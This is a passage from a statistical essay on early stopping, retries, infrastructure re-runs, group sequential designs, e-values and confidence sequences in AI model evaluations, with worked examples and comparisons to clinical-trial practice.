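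Schou and Marschner (2013), in *Meta-analysis of clinical trials with early stopping*, reached the same conclusion by theory and simulation. Pooled estimates were essentially unbiased when stopped trials were included and too small when they were left out. In a later conference abstract, Schou, Marschner and Askie add that completed trials need a separate adjustment if they had interim checks, because they too are a selected group. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* finds that stopping a trial because the treatment looks useless can instead lead to a substantial underestimate of its effect.

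Bassler and colleagues answered that the stopped trials still looked too good, with a ratio of 0.85, when compared with a pool of all the trials, including the stopped ones. They also argued that real evidence doesn't accumulate as it does in simulations, because a spectacular early result can discourage the trials that would correct it, and disappointing trials are less likely to be published. The stopped trials were also more visible, with 68% appearing in leading journals, compared with 30% of the others. In *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit*, the same group later accepted that pooling leads to only trivial overestimates if the trials had proper stopping rules, but still made exceptions for cases where early results discourage later trials or disappointing trials go unpublished.

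Both sides have a point, but the exceptions seem likely to matter more in AI than in medicine, because pooling helps only if somebody publishes the other runs. A developer may publish a single run on a new model and replace the model a few months later, before anyone repeats the test. Readers who have only one early-stopped run should expect the true rate to be less extreme than the reported one. If they have several runs, they should combine them all, including the early-stopped ones, weighted by size.

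### Retrying only the failures

An evaluator who re-runs the failed tasks and keeps any new passes is applying a stopping rule that ends each task at its first pass. Suppose a model passes 60% of its tasks on the first attempt, and the evaluator retries each failure once. If the model has a 60% chance of passing each task on any attempt, the retry turns 60% of the failures into passes, and the score rises to 84%. If it always passes half the tasks and has a 20% chance of passing each of the others, the first score is still 60% on average, but all the failures are hard tasks. The retry then turns only a fifth of them into passes, and the score rises to 68%.

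For two attempts, a task's chance of at least one pass works out at 2p − p². If m is the average of p across the tasks and V is its variance, the score after retrying the failures is

m + m · (1 − m) − V

With m = 0.6, the gain is 24 points when all tasks are alike. In the mixed case, V is 0.16, which reduces the gain to 8 points. Readers can't calculate the one-attempt score from the final score unless they also know how much the tasks vary.

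The agent studied by Ye and colleagues had almost the same initial pass rate, passing 268 of 449 first attempts (60%). A plain retry, with no information about the failure, then fixed 54 of the 181 failures. Counting those as passes would have raised the score to 72%, closer to the 68% of the mixed case than to the 84% for identical tasks. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) explains that each additional pass costs more because the remaining failures are harder on average.

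A score of 72% would be a fair measure of success within two attempts, but it shouldn't be compared with another model's one-attempt score. It also matters who decides to retry. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), an agent system writes its own tests, retries tasks that seem to have failed them, and keeps the second attempt only if it scores higher. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, its success rate rose from 62.0% to 66.0%. That gain counts as part of the system's performance because a user would get it too. An evaluator who retries the tasks that the official grader marked wrong is using information that users don't have.

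Re-running only the successes creates the opposite bias. If the evaluator counts only tasks that pass twice, the 60% falls to 36% when the tasks are alike and to 52% in the mixed case. A developer does something similar by re-running each harmful output that a red team reports and dismissing those that don't recur. With p = 0.01, a second attempt reproduces the output only 1 time in 100, so the measured rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

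### When an infrastructure fault justifies a re-run

Some attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a server outage or a machine that never starts. Re-running such an attempt is legitimate if the fault would have occurred whatever the model did, and if the evaluator identifies it from the logs without regard to the score. The new attempt then only fills in a missing result.

*Async-RBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that handle several tasks at once, requires each planned run to contribute exactly one valid score. A run is repeated under the same settings after a documented infrastructure fault, but never because of a low score, and nobody may pick the best of several valid attempts. *ThunderSync* (2026) also keeps every retry on record, and treats an evaluation as incomplete if a task stays unavailable, instead of dropping the task from the denominator. If the grader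 crashes after the agent has finished, *SWE-Residual* (2026) repeats only the grading, on a saved copy of the agent's work where possible, so that the agent doesn't get a second try.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) used 2,128 runs to measure how often agents damage a simulated company database. In one batch, the provider throttled every request to a leading model, so Khurdi set the batch aside, re-ran all of it and disclosed doing so. In another, the provider returned a "not found" error on all 16 attempts, and Khurdi left those out because no request had reached a model. Once a request did reach a model, the run counted even if it later ended in an error, which left little room for choosing runs by their results.

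Agents can also cause crashes, which makes the case for a re-run much weaker. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that up to 6% of tasks on a coding benchmark failed because of machine errors. Many of these were memory failures, and a model that starts by installing a large set of tools is more likely to run out of memory than one that writes lean code. Most of the tasks that crashed under the strictest limits would have failed anyway. Raising the limits to three times the recommended level removed most of the errors with no clear change in the score. Removing the limits raised the score by 6 points over the strictest setting, partly because the agents could use previously impossible approaches. An evaluator who re-runs crashed tasks with more memory is therefore giving the model an easier test.

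Published rules differ on which failures may be re-run. *InfraBench* (2026) retries failures that occur before the agent starts work, but counts it as a failure if the agent then breaks its own environment. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark of agents that search personal files, is more lenient. It keeps wrong answers as failures but allows re-runs after empty answers, output that the grader can't parse, and hard timeouts, all of which the model itself can cause. Suppose a model passes 60% of attempts, answers 20% wrongly and times out on 20%. One re-run of the timeouts raises its score to 72%, and re-running until every task has an answer raises it to 75%. A model that passes 60% and answers the other 40% wrongly stays at 60%.

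Excluding faulty attempts has similar risks when there are many. In one analysis of results from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) filtered out infrastructure failures that made up roughly 27% of the attempts. If a model passes 60% of the remaining attempts, its pass rate over all attempts could be anywhere from 44%, if every excluded attempt would have failed, to 71%, if every one would have passed. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) offers the simple safeguard of reporting the number of scored runs divided by the number planned. One of its comparisons also counts every unscored run as a failure.

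### Signs of trouble in a report

The decisions behind a result often affect the numbers, but readers usually can't see them. The easiest sign to spot is an odd sample size. Evaluators tend to plan a round number of attempts, such as 100 or 500, so a total of 137 needs an explanation. So does a total that doesn't fit the design. In *Terminal Bench 2.0 — Analysis* (2026), the GitHub user simonw counted 10,947 attempts from 27 submissions on 89 tasks. Five attempts per task for every submission would have made 12,015, and no equal number per task gives 10,947. Crashes or different plans may well explain the gap, so it is best to check each submission's attempt counts before comparing scores.

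Running extra batches for only some models is more serious, because it suggests that somebody reacted to the results. Suppose two models are equally good, and a developer doubles the length of the test only if his own model is behind. His model will finish ahead about 62% of the time, or 75% if he discards the first batch and reports only the second. Unequal numbers of attempts can also be innocent. Khurdi gave three of the nine models 32 attempts at one important task and the others 16, under a protocol fixed before the main runs.

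A result just past a threshold is a weaker sign, but easy to check. Someone who looks often and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will usually stop only slightly below it, because each new batch moves the p-value only a little. By contrast, a run of fixed size with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference gives a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 only about 3% of the time. One such value proves little, but several in the same report are hard to explain by chance. The same applies to a rate exactly on a round number, such as the 2 in 40 from the evaluator who had decided to stop at 5%.

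## Planning interim checks and extensions in advance

If an evaluator checks the results five times as they come in, and judges each check as if it were the only one, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 14%. If she plans the checks in advance, she can keep the rate at 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each one. Medical statisticians call such a plan a group sequential design because the results come in groups.

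She first fixes the claim, the test, the maximum number of attempts and the number of looks. Then she divides her 5% false-positive allowance among the looks. She sets each look's threshold so that the chance that the first false positive occurs at that look equals its share. At each look she tests all the results so far and stops if they cross the threshold. If they never do, she reports that she has not established a difference.

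For rare outputs, she can calculate the shares by exact counting. In the test of the developer's promise that p is at most 0.01, five looks with uncorrected thresholds had a false-positive rate of 5.8%. Raising only the first threshold, from two harmful outputs in 20 attempts to three, lowers the rate to 4.9%. If p is really 0.05, this corrected plan detects the broken promise 81% of the time and takes 65 attempts on average. A single test after 100 attempts, with a threshold of four, detects it 74% of the time and always takes 100. This comparison slightly favors the five-look plan, because the single test has a false-positive rate of only 1.8% when 5% is permitted.

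### Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming thresholds

Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 that every look should have the same threshold. Two years later Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed thresholds that start very high and fall at each later look. For five equally spaced looks, their threshold at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k). The table applies both designs to two models with pass rates near 50%, tested on 500 tasks each. *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983) lists the z thresholds, and the p-values come from a textbook chapter, *Sequential methods and trial protocols*.

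| Tasks per model | Pocock: z | p-value | Gap needed | O'Brien–Fleming: z | p-value | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.41 | 0.0158 | 17 points | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 32 points |
| 200 | 2.41 | 0.0158 | 12 points | 3.23 | 0.0013 | 16 points |
| 300 | 2.41 | 0.0158 | 10 points | 2.63 | 0.0085 | 11 points |
| 400 | 2.41 | 0.0158 | 9 points | 2.28 | 0.0228 | 8 points |
| 500 | 2.41 | 0.0158 | 8 points | 2.04 | 0.0417 | 6 points |

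Pocock's design makes it easier to stop early, but the full run is longer. To keep a 90% chance of detecting a given difference, the evaluator must plan for about 21% more tasks than she would need in a fixed run, which has no interim looks. With O'Brien–Fleming, she needs about 3% more. If the difference is as large as she planned for, she will use on average about 69% of the fixed run's tasks with Pocock and 75% with O'Brien–Fleming. If there is no difference, she will nearly always run all the planned tasks, including the extra ones.

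I would usually pick O'Brien–Fleming for an AI evaluation because it requires very strong evidence to stop early, when results can be misleading. Broken tools and misconfigured graders tend to show up in the first batch, and if a benchmark file is sorted by topic or difficulty, the early tasks differ from the later ones. Shuffling the tasks fixes the ordering problem but not the faulty tools or graders. The Haybittle–Peto rule is simpler still. It requires a p-value below 0.001 at every interim look and the usual 0.05 at the end. It keeps the overall false-positive rate only approximately at 5%, but you can apply it without software.

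### When the timing of the looks is not fixed

Both designs assume that the evaluator knows the number and spacing of the looks. This assumption proved awkward in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which DeMets and Lan (1994) describe in *Interim Analysis*. The trial gave 3,837 patients either propranolol or a placebo and had O'Brien–Fleming thresholds for seven looks. At the sixth, the test statistic was 2.82 against a threshold of 2.23, and the monitoring board ended the trial almost a year early. But the board had met on calendar dates rather than after equal numbers of deaths, and critics asked which threshold would have applied if it had called an extra meeting.

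Lan and DeMets's answer was to fix the rate at which the run uses up its permitted error, and let the looks fall where they may. A spending function gives the total error that the evaluator may have used once a fraction t of the planned attempts is in. It rises from 0 at the start to 5% at the end. Two common choices, for a two-sided 5% test, are:

- Pocock type: 0.05 · ln(1 + 1.718t)
- O'Brien–Fleming type: 4 · [1 − Φ(2.24/√t)]

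Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Halfway through, the Pocock type has used 3.1 of the 5 points and the O'Brien–Fleming type only 0.3. Suppose an outage interrupts a 500-attempt run after 130 attempts, and the evaluator checks the results then. With t = 0.26, the Pocock type allows 1.8 points so far, which puts the threshold at 2.36. She can calculate this without knowing when she will look again, but she needs to know the total number of attempts, because t is a fraction of it.

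This freedom can be abused, since an evaluator who sees z just below the threshold may want to look again very soon. DeMets and Lan report that, with the usual spending functions, looking more than twice as often after seeing a strong trend barely changes the error rate, though someone trying hard to cheat with a badly chosen function can double the error rate. The US drug regulator, the FDA, is stricter in its 2019 guidance on adaptive trials. It asks for an approximate schedule, which should change only for reasons unrelated to the results, such as slow recruitment. Under that rule, an AI team could take an extra look because a batch finished late, but not because the score was close.

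### Which reasons for stopping need a correction

Arviv and colleagues' proposal for adaptive benchmarking lists several reasons to end a run besides a clear difference. Whether the evaluator needs a correction depends on what she will claim when she stops.

| Reason to stop | Does it need a correction for repeated looks? |
|---|---|
| One model is clearly better | Yes |
| The score is clearly above or below a set threshold | Yes |
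| Equivalence: the gap clearly lies within a margin set beforehand | Yes, because each look is another chance to declare two different models equivalent |
| Futility: a useful result has become unlikely | Not to control false positives, but the run will miss more real effects |
| The estimate is precise enough | Only if the width of the interval depends on the results so far |
| The budget or deadline has arrived | No, if the limit had nothing to do with the results |

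People most often go wrong when they stop a run at a target precision. If the pass rate is near 50%, the width of the interval depends almost entirely on the number of attempts, so stopping at a target width is nearly the same as fixing the length in advance. For rare outputs, the width depends heavily on how many times the output has appeared, so the interim checks need a correction. The same applies to stopping when further attempts hardly narrow the interval.

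Futility stopping can shorten runs considerably. For example, the corrected plan for the developer's promise could also stop the run if the first 40 attempts are all clean. When p is 0.01, this rule cuts the average run from 98 attempts to 58 and lowers the false-positive rate from 4.9% to 4.4%. But it also lowers the chance of detecting a p of 0.05 from 81% to 76%. Stopping under this rule does not show that the model is free of failures, because a model with p = 0.01 has a two in three chance of producing 40 clean attempts.

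Some planners are tempted to use that drop in false positives to relax the thresholds for success. Doing so makes the futility rule binding, meaning that the run must stop if the rule's condition is met. If it continues anyway, the false-positive rate is no longer controlled, and the FDA says it would probably consider such a trial to have failed, whatever its final result. A draft guideline from the ICH, the international body that harmonises drug-trial rules, recommends nonbinding futility rules, which leave the success thresholds unchanged. I think that is right for AI evaluations too, since a team may have good reasons to continue after an unpromising first half, and will rarely admit afterwards that the rule had been binding.

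### Savings on a leaderboard of 206 models

Arviv and colleagues used a Pocock design to get the 80% saving at a margin of 2.5 points. They tested it on stored results from the Open VLM Leaderboard, which covers 206 models that process images and text, on 31 benchmarks. The first check came after 600 examples, with another after every 100 more. A margin of 2 points required about 30% of the examples, and a margin of 1.5 points required about half. A diminishing-returns rule saved 44% of the examples and lost only 0.132 points of precision.

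Some of this saving arises because the benchmark's overall score gives every dataset equal weight. The small, variable datasets therefore contribute most of the uncertainty, and adding examples from the large ones barely reduces it. Going from 8,000 examples to all 14,400 narrowed the interval's total width only from 2.9 to 2.7 points. Someone testing one model on one uniform set of tasks should expect to save less.

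When two models are compared, the number of examples saved depends on the gap between their scores. Across 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models, gaps above 2 points usually needed at most 40% of the examples, while gaps below 1.2 points typically needed all of them. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) makes the same point about sequential methods in general. This matters because the expensive decisions tend to be between models with close scores. If the evaluator treats models that differ by less than 2 points as equivalent, many of the closest pairs also need fewer examples.

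Arviv and colleagues also report that their method separated 76% of the pairs, against 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. I would not give this difference much weight, because their method could continue to the full 14,400 examples when a pair was close, while the fixed sample always stopped at 1,200. They also note that the test they used for the fixed sample is more powerful per example.

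They claim that a user can in principle stop for any reason and keep the statistical guarantees, which is true at the planned looks. The 5% covers a false positive at any of those looks, so stopping early out of boredom or lack of money only removes opportunities for one. The corrected intervals also remain valid, because in 95% of runs all of them contain the true value, including the one at which the user stops.

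The guarantee on the false-positive rate does not hold if an evaluator continues past the planned number of looks. An evaluator who uses the five-look Pocock threshold of 2.41 and then takes ten looks has a false-positive rate of about 7%. Allowing an unlimited number of looks requires a different kind of threshold. The guarantee also does not cover the reported difference, which early stopping still exaggerates. To correct for this, the FDA advises planning an adjusted estimate before the trial begins.

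The guarantee has a larger gap when many models are compared. Arviv and colleagues compare models in pairs and, to keep the study simple, do not correct for making many comparisons. Five equally good models form ten pairs. With an ordinary 5% test on each pair, the chance of finding at least one false difference is about 29%, and sequential looks that hold each pair at 5% do not reduce it. Testing each pair at 0.5% would keep the total under 5%, but would lose some of the savings from stopping early. A team that compares only one new model with its predecessor does not need this correction.

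### Extending a run

An evaluator can use the combined pass rate of both models to update her estimate of how many tasks she needs, and extend the run to match, as long as she doesn't check which model is ahead. The FDA guidance accepts this kind of change because it has little or no effect on the false-positive rate in most tests for a difference.

If the size of an extension depends on the interim results, pooling the old and new results lets the evaluator choose how much a bad start will count. She can add just enough tasks to dilute a slightly disappointing first stage, or stop after a lucky one. If she always picks the most favourable extension, a one-sided test with a nominal error rate of 2.5% has a real error rate of about 6.2%. Halving the nominal rate still leaves a real rate of 3.3%, which is above the intended 2.5%.

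A combination test removes the problem by fixing in advance how much each stage counts. The evaluator calculates z₁ from the first stage alone and z₂ from the second stage alone, and combines them as

z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, where w₁² + w₂² = 1

*Adaptive enrichment trials* explains why this works. If there is no real difference, z₂ follows the standard normal distribution regardless of the first-stage results and how many tasks the evaluator then added. It is therefore independent of z₁, and the weighted sum is also standard normal. The evaluator can decide on the extension for any reason, as long as she does not change the weights.

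The drawback is that attempts no longer count equally. If the two stages have equal weight and the second is four times the size of the first, each attempt in the second stage counts half as much as one in the first. Some statisticians object on principle that every patient in a clinical trial should count equally.

Teams need to plan interim checks and extensions in advance. A team that interrupts a fixed run halfway can still redesign the rest if, given the results so far, the new design has no more chance of a false positive than the old one had. But once a planned run of 100 attempts has ended without a significant result, that chance is zero, so no weighting of the old and new results can justify an extension that the team thought of only then. The honest course is to report both the finished run and the new attempts, treating the new attempts as a second run.

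### Extending only when the result is promising

Ordinary pooling is safe in one case, when a run is extended only if its interim result is good enough. Chen, DeMets and Lan (2004), in *Increasing the sample size when the unblinded interim result is promising*, showed that such an extension does not raise the false-positive rate if conditional power is above 50%, which means that the run is more likely than not to end in a significant result if the current trend continues.

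The reason is that new attempts dilute a lead when there is no real difference behind it. Suppose the evaluator looks after n attempts, sees z₁, and extends the run to N attempts in total, with a final threshold of c. If there is no real difference, her chance of a false positive from there is

1 − Φ((c√N − z₁√n) / √(N − n))

Given an interim z-score of z₁ after n observations, the chance of a false positive falls as the final sample size N grows beyond the planned size N₀, provided that z₁ is at least c√(n/N₀), where c is the final significance threshold. For a look at the halfway point and a threshold of 1.96, z₁ must be at least 1.39, the value at which conditional power reaches 50%. *Sample size re-assessment leading to a raised sample size does not inflate* (Broberg, 2013) found that the minimum conditional power can be somewhat lower for large extensions. With a look at 55 of 110 planned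 observations, adding 40 requires a conditional power of at least 43%, and doubling the total requires at least 36%.

Critics accept the arithmetic but doubt that this approach, known as the "promising zone" design, is a good use of patients. A systematic review by Edwards, Walters and colleagues (2020) cites work by Christopher Jennison and Bruce Turnbull showing that the largest gain in power per added patient lies outside the zone. The ordinary test is also stricter than it needs to be after such an extension. The rule works only if people follow it, which outsiders can rarely check. Only eight of the 171 records that Edwards and colleagues reviewed gave the limits of the zone.

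In AI evaluations, I think a developer whose model is comfortably ahead has little desire to spend more on testing. Developers are more likely to want an extension when their model is behind or barely level, which is when pooling the original and added results is unsafe. A team that expects to want an extension should plan a combination test.

### A two-stage comparison

Suppose a lab wants to know whether a new model completes more hacking tasks than its predecessor. The evaluator plans 200 attempts per model, an interim check, and then another 200 attempts per model. She gives the two stages equal weight and uses O'Brien–Fleming z-score thresholds of 2.80 at the interim check and 1.98 at the end. At the interim check, she can raise the second stage to 600 attempts per model, but should normally stop if the new model is behind.

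In the first stage, the old model succeeds 60 times (30%) and the new one 69 times (34.5%), so z₁ is 0.96. That is far below 2.80, but the new model is ahead, so she continues. If the trend holds, a second stage of 200 has a 19% chance of taking the combined result past 1.98, and one of 600 has a 43% chance, so she chooses 600.

In the second stage, the old model succeeds 180 times (30%) and the new one 209 times (34.8%), so z₂ is 1.79. The combined result is (0.96 + 1.79)/√2 = 1.95, just short of her threshold of 1.98. Pooling all 800 attempts per model would have given 2.03, a significant result, but she can't use it because she extended the run when z₁ was only 0.96. With her threshold, pooling is sure to be safe only if z₁ is at least 1.40. If the new model had succeeded 74 times in the first stage instead of 69, z₁ would have been 1.48 and she could have pooled.

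So she does not report that the new model is better at hacking, but she can't report that the two are equally good either, because the 95% interval from the same weighted test runs from just below zero to 9.5 points in the new model's favour. If the lab's policy is to tighten its safeguards unless it can rule out a rise of 5 points, it has to tighten them, since the interval includes rises of that size.

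## Methods that stay valid whenever the run stops

Interim checks planned in advance work only if the evaluator keeps to the maximum number of attempts she planned, and she can't extend the run once it has ended. Other methods let her check the results after every attempt, stop for any reason and resume later, but she needs stronger evidence to reach a conclusion.

### Wald's two boundaries

The oldest of these methods is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald (1945) set out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. It compares two values of p. Suppose the developer promises that p is at most 1%, and the evaluator would be worried by 5%. After every attempt, she divides the probability of her results so far at p = 5% by their probability at p = 1%. Each success multiplies this ratio by 5 (0.05/0.01), and each failure multiplies it by about 0.96 (0.95/0.99).

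The ratio starts at 1. She disputes the promise if the ratio reaches an upper boundary and accepts the promise if the ratio falls to a lower one. Wald derived the boundaries from two error rates: α, the chance of wrongly disputing the promise when p is 1%, and β, the chance of wrongly accepting it when p is 5%. The boundaries are approximately (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α), which come to 18 and 0.105 if α is 5% and β is 10%. Moving them out slightly, to 1/α = 20 and β = 0.1, guarantees that the error rates are no higher than α and β.

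With those boundaries, she disputes the promise if the second success comes by attempt 7, the third by attempt 47 or the fourth by attempt 87. The limit rises by 40 attempts for each further success. She accepts the promise if the first 56 attempts all fail, or if only one of the first 96 succeeds. The run takes 87 attempts on average if p is 1% and 74 if p is 5%. A run of fixed length needs 132 attempts to keep both errors within the same limits.

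In 1948, Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates at least as low as this one needs fewer attempts on average when p is 1% or 5%. Their proof doesn't cover the values in between, and runs take longest near p = 2.5%, where the likelihood ratio has no tendency to rise or fall. Accepting the promise means only that the results are at least ten times as probable at p = 1% as at p = 5%, and a model with p = 2% will usually get the same verdict.

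### The ratio as a bettor's wealth

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, treat this ratio as the wealth of someone betting against the hypothesis. The evaluator starts with $1 and reinvests everything at each attempt. A success multiplies her money by 5 and a failure by 0.96. If p is exactly 1%, her average return on a dollar is

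0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.9596 = 1

so the game is fair. If p is below 1%, she loses money on average. Only if p is above 1% can she expect to gain, so a large fortune is evidence against the promise.

Her wealth is an e-value, which measures evidence against a hypothesis and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. A running e-value that keeps this property whenever the run stops is called an e-process. E-values put the evidence from the three evaluators introduced at the start on one scale, even though they stopped in different ways. One success in 100 attempts gives an e-value of 0.08, a first success on attempt 30 gives 1.5, and two successes in 40 attempts give 5.2. The third evaluator's worrying 5% success rate is therefore only weak evidence that the promise is false.

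For a 5% false-positive rate, the threshold for strong evidence is 20. This follows from Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939. In a simple example, a thousand evaluators each start with $1, test a model that keeps the promise, and stop betting if they reach $20. The game is at best fair at every attempt, so no stopping rule can raise their expected wealth above $1 each, or $1,000 in total. Nobody's wealth can fall below zero, so if more than 50 of them reached $20 on average, the group's expected total would exceed $1,000. On average, then, at most 5% of them ever reach $20, however long they play.

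Ramdas and colleagues call the inequality "quite tight" in practice, but it is looser when successes are rare, because a single success can take the evaluator from $12 to $60, far past the $20 target. In this example, the chance of ever reaching $20 when p is 1% is about 3%, so the test is stricter than it needs to be.

### Extending a run at will

Suppose the evaluator has three successes after 60 attempts, which gives her an e-value of about 12, and her budget runs out. She later finds more money and resumes. If a fourth success comes within the next 27 attempts, her e-value passes 20 and she can dispute the promise. The 5% guarantee still holds, even if she hadn't planned the extension and asked for the money because 12 looked promising. If p is at most 1%, a bettor holding $12 will end with at most $12 on average, whatever she does next, so deciding to continue gives her no advantage.

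She must resume from 12, though. If her e-value had fallen to 0.1 and she restarted at 1, dropping the earlier attempts, she would be repeating the run until it gave the result she wanted. She also cannot report the highest e-value she reached as her current evidence, because the peak of an e-process is not an e-value. But Ville's inequality covers every moment of the run, so once the e-value reaches 20, the rejection stands even if later failures lower the e-value.

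Here is how this test compares with the designs from earlier sections:

| Test of "p is at most 1%" | False-positive rate at p = 1% | Chance of detecting p = 5% | Average attempts at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look after 100 attempts | 1.8% | 74% | 100 |
| Five planned looks, at most 100 attempts | 4.9% | 81% | 65 |
| E-value after every attempt, at most 100 | 2.0% | 69% | 63 |
| The same run, extended to at most 200 | 2.7% | 92% | 80 |

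A team that knows it will stop by attempt 100 does better with five planned looks at the results than with an e-value. E-values suit teams that can't commit to a stopping point in advance. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models understand financial charts, uses an e-process because runs through a paid interface often end when the budget runs out or the provider withdraws the model.

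The evaluator also has to choose which rate to bet on. If p is 2%, twice the promised rate, her bet on 5% makes money on average, but only because a few runs win enormous sums. In a long run her e-value will almost certainly shrink towards zero, as it does whenever p is below about 2.5%. She can instead put half of her dollar on 2% and half on 5%, and add the two fortunes. The total is still a valid e-value if she fixed the split before the run. Even so, at p = 2% the total takes about a thousand attempts on average to reach 20.

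Another option is to update the bet before each attempt, using the success rate so far. Ramdas and colleagues warn against using the raw rate. If the first ten attempts all fail, that rate is zero, and someone who bets everything on p = 0 goes bankrupt at the first success and can never recover. Moving the estimate slightly above zero avoids this.

### Confidence sequences

An evaluator who wants a range for p can run such a test on every possible value at once. Each value has its own bettor, and she discards the value when that bettor's wealth reaches 20. The sets of values that remain after each attempt form a confidence sequence, which Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) define in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* as a series of intervals that is valid over an unlimited time. With 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true value, including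 the last one, whatever her reason for stopping.

For rare outputs, this makes her interval much wider. One success in a planned run of 100 attempts gave a Wilson interval from 0.2% to 5.4%. If she instead spreads her bets evenly over all rates from 0 to 100%, the confidence sequence for the same result runs from almost zero to 9.5%. Spreading them only over rates up to 10%, because she expects a rare output, lowers the upper end to 7.1%. She has to choose the spread before the run, but a poor choice only makes the interval wider, and it remains valid.

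*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives the general price. Leaving out constants, the best possible widths after n attempts shrink like

- fixed length: √(ln(1/α) / n)
- confidence sequence: √((ln(1/α) + ln ln n) / n)

The extra term grows slowly, from 1.5 at a hundred attempts to 2.6 at a million. The constants matter more in practice. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2023) explains that many confidence sequences can be tuned to be tightest at a chosen number of attempts. Even at that number, a standard 95% sequence of this type extends 3.04 standard errors either side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval and 2.41 for Pocock's design with five looks. On 1,000 tasks with a pass rate near 50%, the sequence gives plus or minus 4.8 percentage points, and the ordinary interval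 gives 3.1. Matching the ordinary interval's width takes about 2.4 times as many tasks.

That standard sequence is also only approximate. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) presents it as a simple modification of the usual interval, and both rely on plenty of data. In the experiments of *Semiparametric Efficient Inference in Adaptive Experiments*, most of the sequence's errors came early in the run. An evaluator looking for rare outputs should prefer an exact method, such as the betting one above, because her early attempts may contain no successes.

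### A fixed set of questions or a wider population

A benchmark score can describe performance on the benchmark's own questions or on all the questions that might have been on it. If the evaluator cares only about the 500 questions in a benchmark, her uncertainty disappears once she has asked them all. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) built confidence sequences for this case in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*. After 400 random questions, only 100 answers are missing, so the intervals are narrower than they would be if the questions came from an unlimited pool.

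The saving does not carry over to the wider population. *CELEUS*, which stops a run once its interval is narrow enough, widens the interval for that population by a correction that depends on the size of the whole benchmark. The correction is 0.4 points either way for a benchmark of 115,700 questions and 6.6 points for one of 500. It doesn't shrink as the run continues, so if the benchmark has fewer than about 3,500 questions, the interval for the wider population cannot narrow to 5 points from end to end, even if the model answers every question.

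Because the model's responses are random, the evaluator should treat repeated attempts at one prompt as draws from an endless supply, not from a fixed list that could be exhausted.

The evaluator also has to decide which mixture of questions the score should describe. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) separates that target mixture from the one she samples. Suppose chemistry makes up 10% of users' requests but half of her attempts. She can still estimate the rate for users with a single confidence sequence if she counts each chemistry attempt 0.2 times and each non-chemistry attempt 1.8 times.

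Guaranteeing a separate interval for every topic takes many more attempts. In Hait's simplest case, with J equally important topics, combining their separate intervals makes the overall interval at least √J times as wide as the one from a single sequence. With four topics, it is at least twice as wide, and matching the single sequence's width takes about four times as many attempts. An evaluator who needs only the overall rate should use the single sequence instead of guaranteeing an interval for each topic.

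### How much AI evaluators save

The savings are largest when the answer becomes clear early. In *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a certificate called BranchCert on a model that rewrites its own instructions, proposing eight new versions in each round. A version qualified if it scored at least 2 points higher than the current one on 1,500 mathematics problems and lost no more than 2 points on 1,500 general-knowledge questions. Scoring the current version and all eight new ones on every question takes 27,000 results.

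BranchCert puts the questions in one random order for all the versions, so it needs each of the current version's scores only once. It uses scores from earlier rounds to predict the differences between versions, and bets only on the prediction errors. Across six series of eight rounds, each replayed in eight different orders, it read 19.4% of the score table on average and never gave a wrong verdict. A method that gave every unread score its worst possible value needed 39.9%. Testing on random subsets of about the same size as BranchCert's, without error control, gave the right verdict 78.9% of the time.

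No version qualified in 41 of the 48 rounds. This helps explain the saving, because it takes few questions to reject a version that is clearly worse. Wang and colleagues also tried a common shortcut that accepts the first version to beat the current one on three mathematics problems without doing worse on a few control questions. In 57.8% of runs, the shortcut accepted a version that did not qualify.

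The savings are harder to judge when the goal is a precise score. CELEUS uses a smaller model to predict which answers will be wrong, then picks the questions where those predictions are likely to be least reliable. To reach an interval 5 points wide from end to end, it typically needed 3,156, 3,242 and 5,840 questions on three large benchmarks, 54% to 62% fewer than a plain e-process with random sampling. Less than half of that saving comes from the smaller model, because a version of CELEUS without it, which sampled questions at random, already needed 37% to 46% fewer than the plain e-process.

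But the plain e-process is a baseline that needs many questions. An ordinary 95% interval is 5 points wide after at most about 1,540 random questions, if the evaluator fixes that number in advance. Someone who only wants a precise score may therefore need fewer questions with an ordinary fixed run. However, CELEUS's guarantee doesn't depend on large-sample approximations, and its interval stays valid if the run ends sooner than expected.

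The CELEUS paper also criticises an earlier certified method, Cer-Eval, which divides the questions into groups and adjusts the groups as results come in. The paper accepts that Cer-Eval's proof holds for fixed groups, and objects only that it doesn't cover groups that change with the data. In a simulation built to expose this weakness, Cer-Eval's 95% intervals missed the true score 16.1% of the time at the point where it stopped, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS. Because of that design, 16.1% isn't an estimate of how often Cer-Eval fails in normal use. On a real benchmark, CELEUS needed 16% to 37% fewer questions than Cer-Eval.

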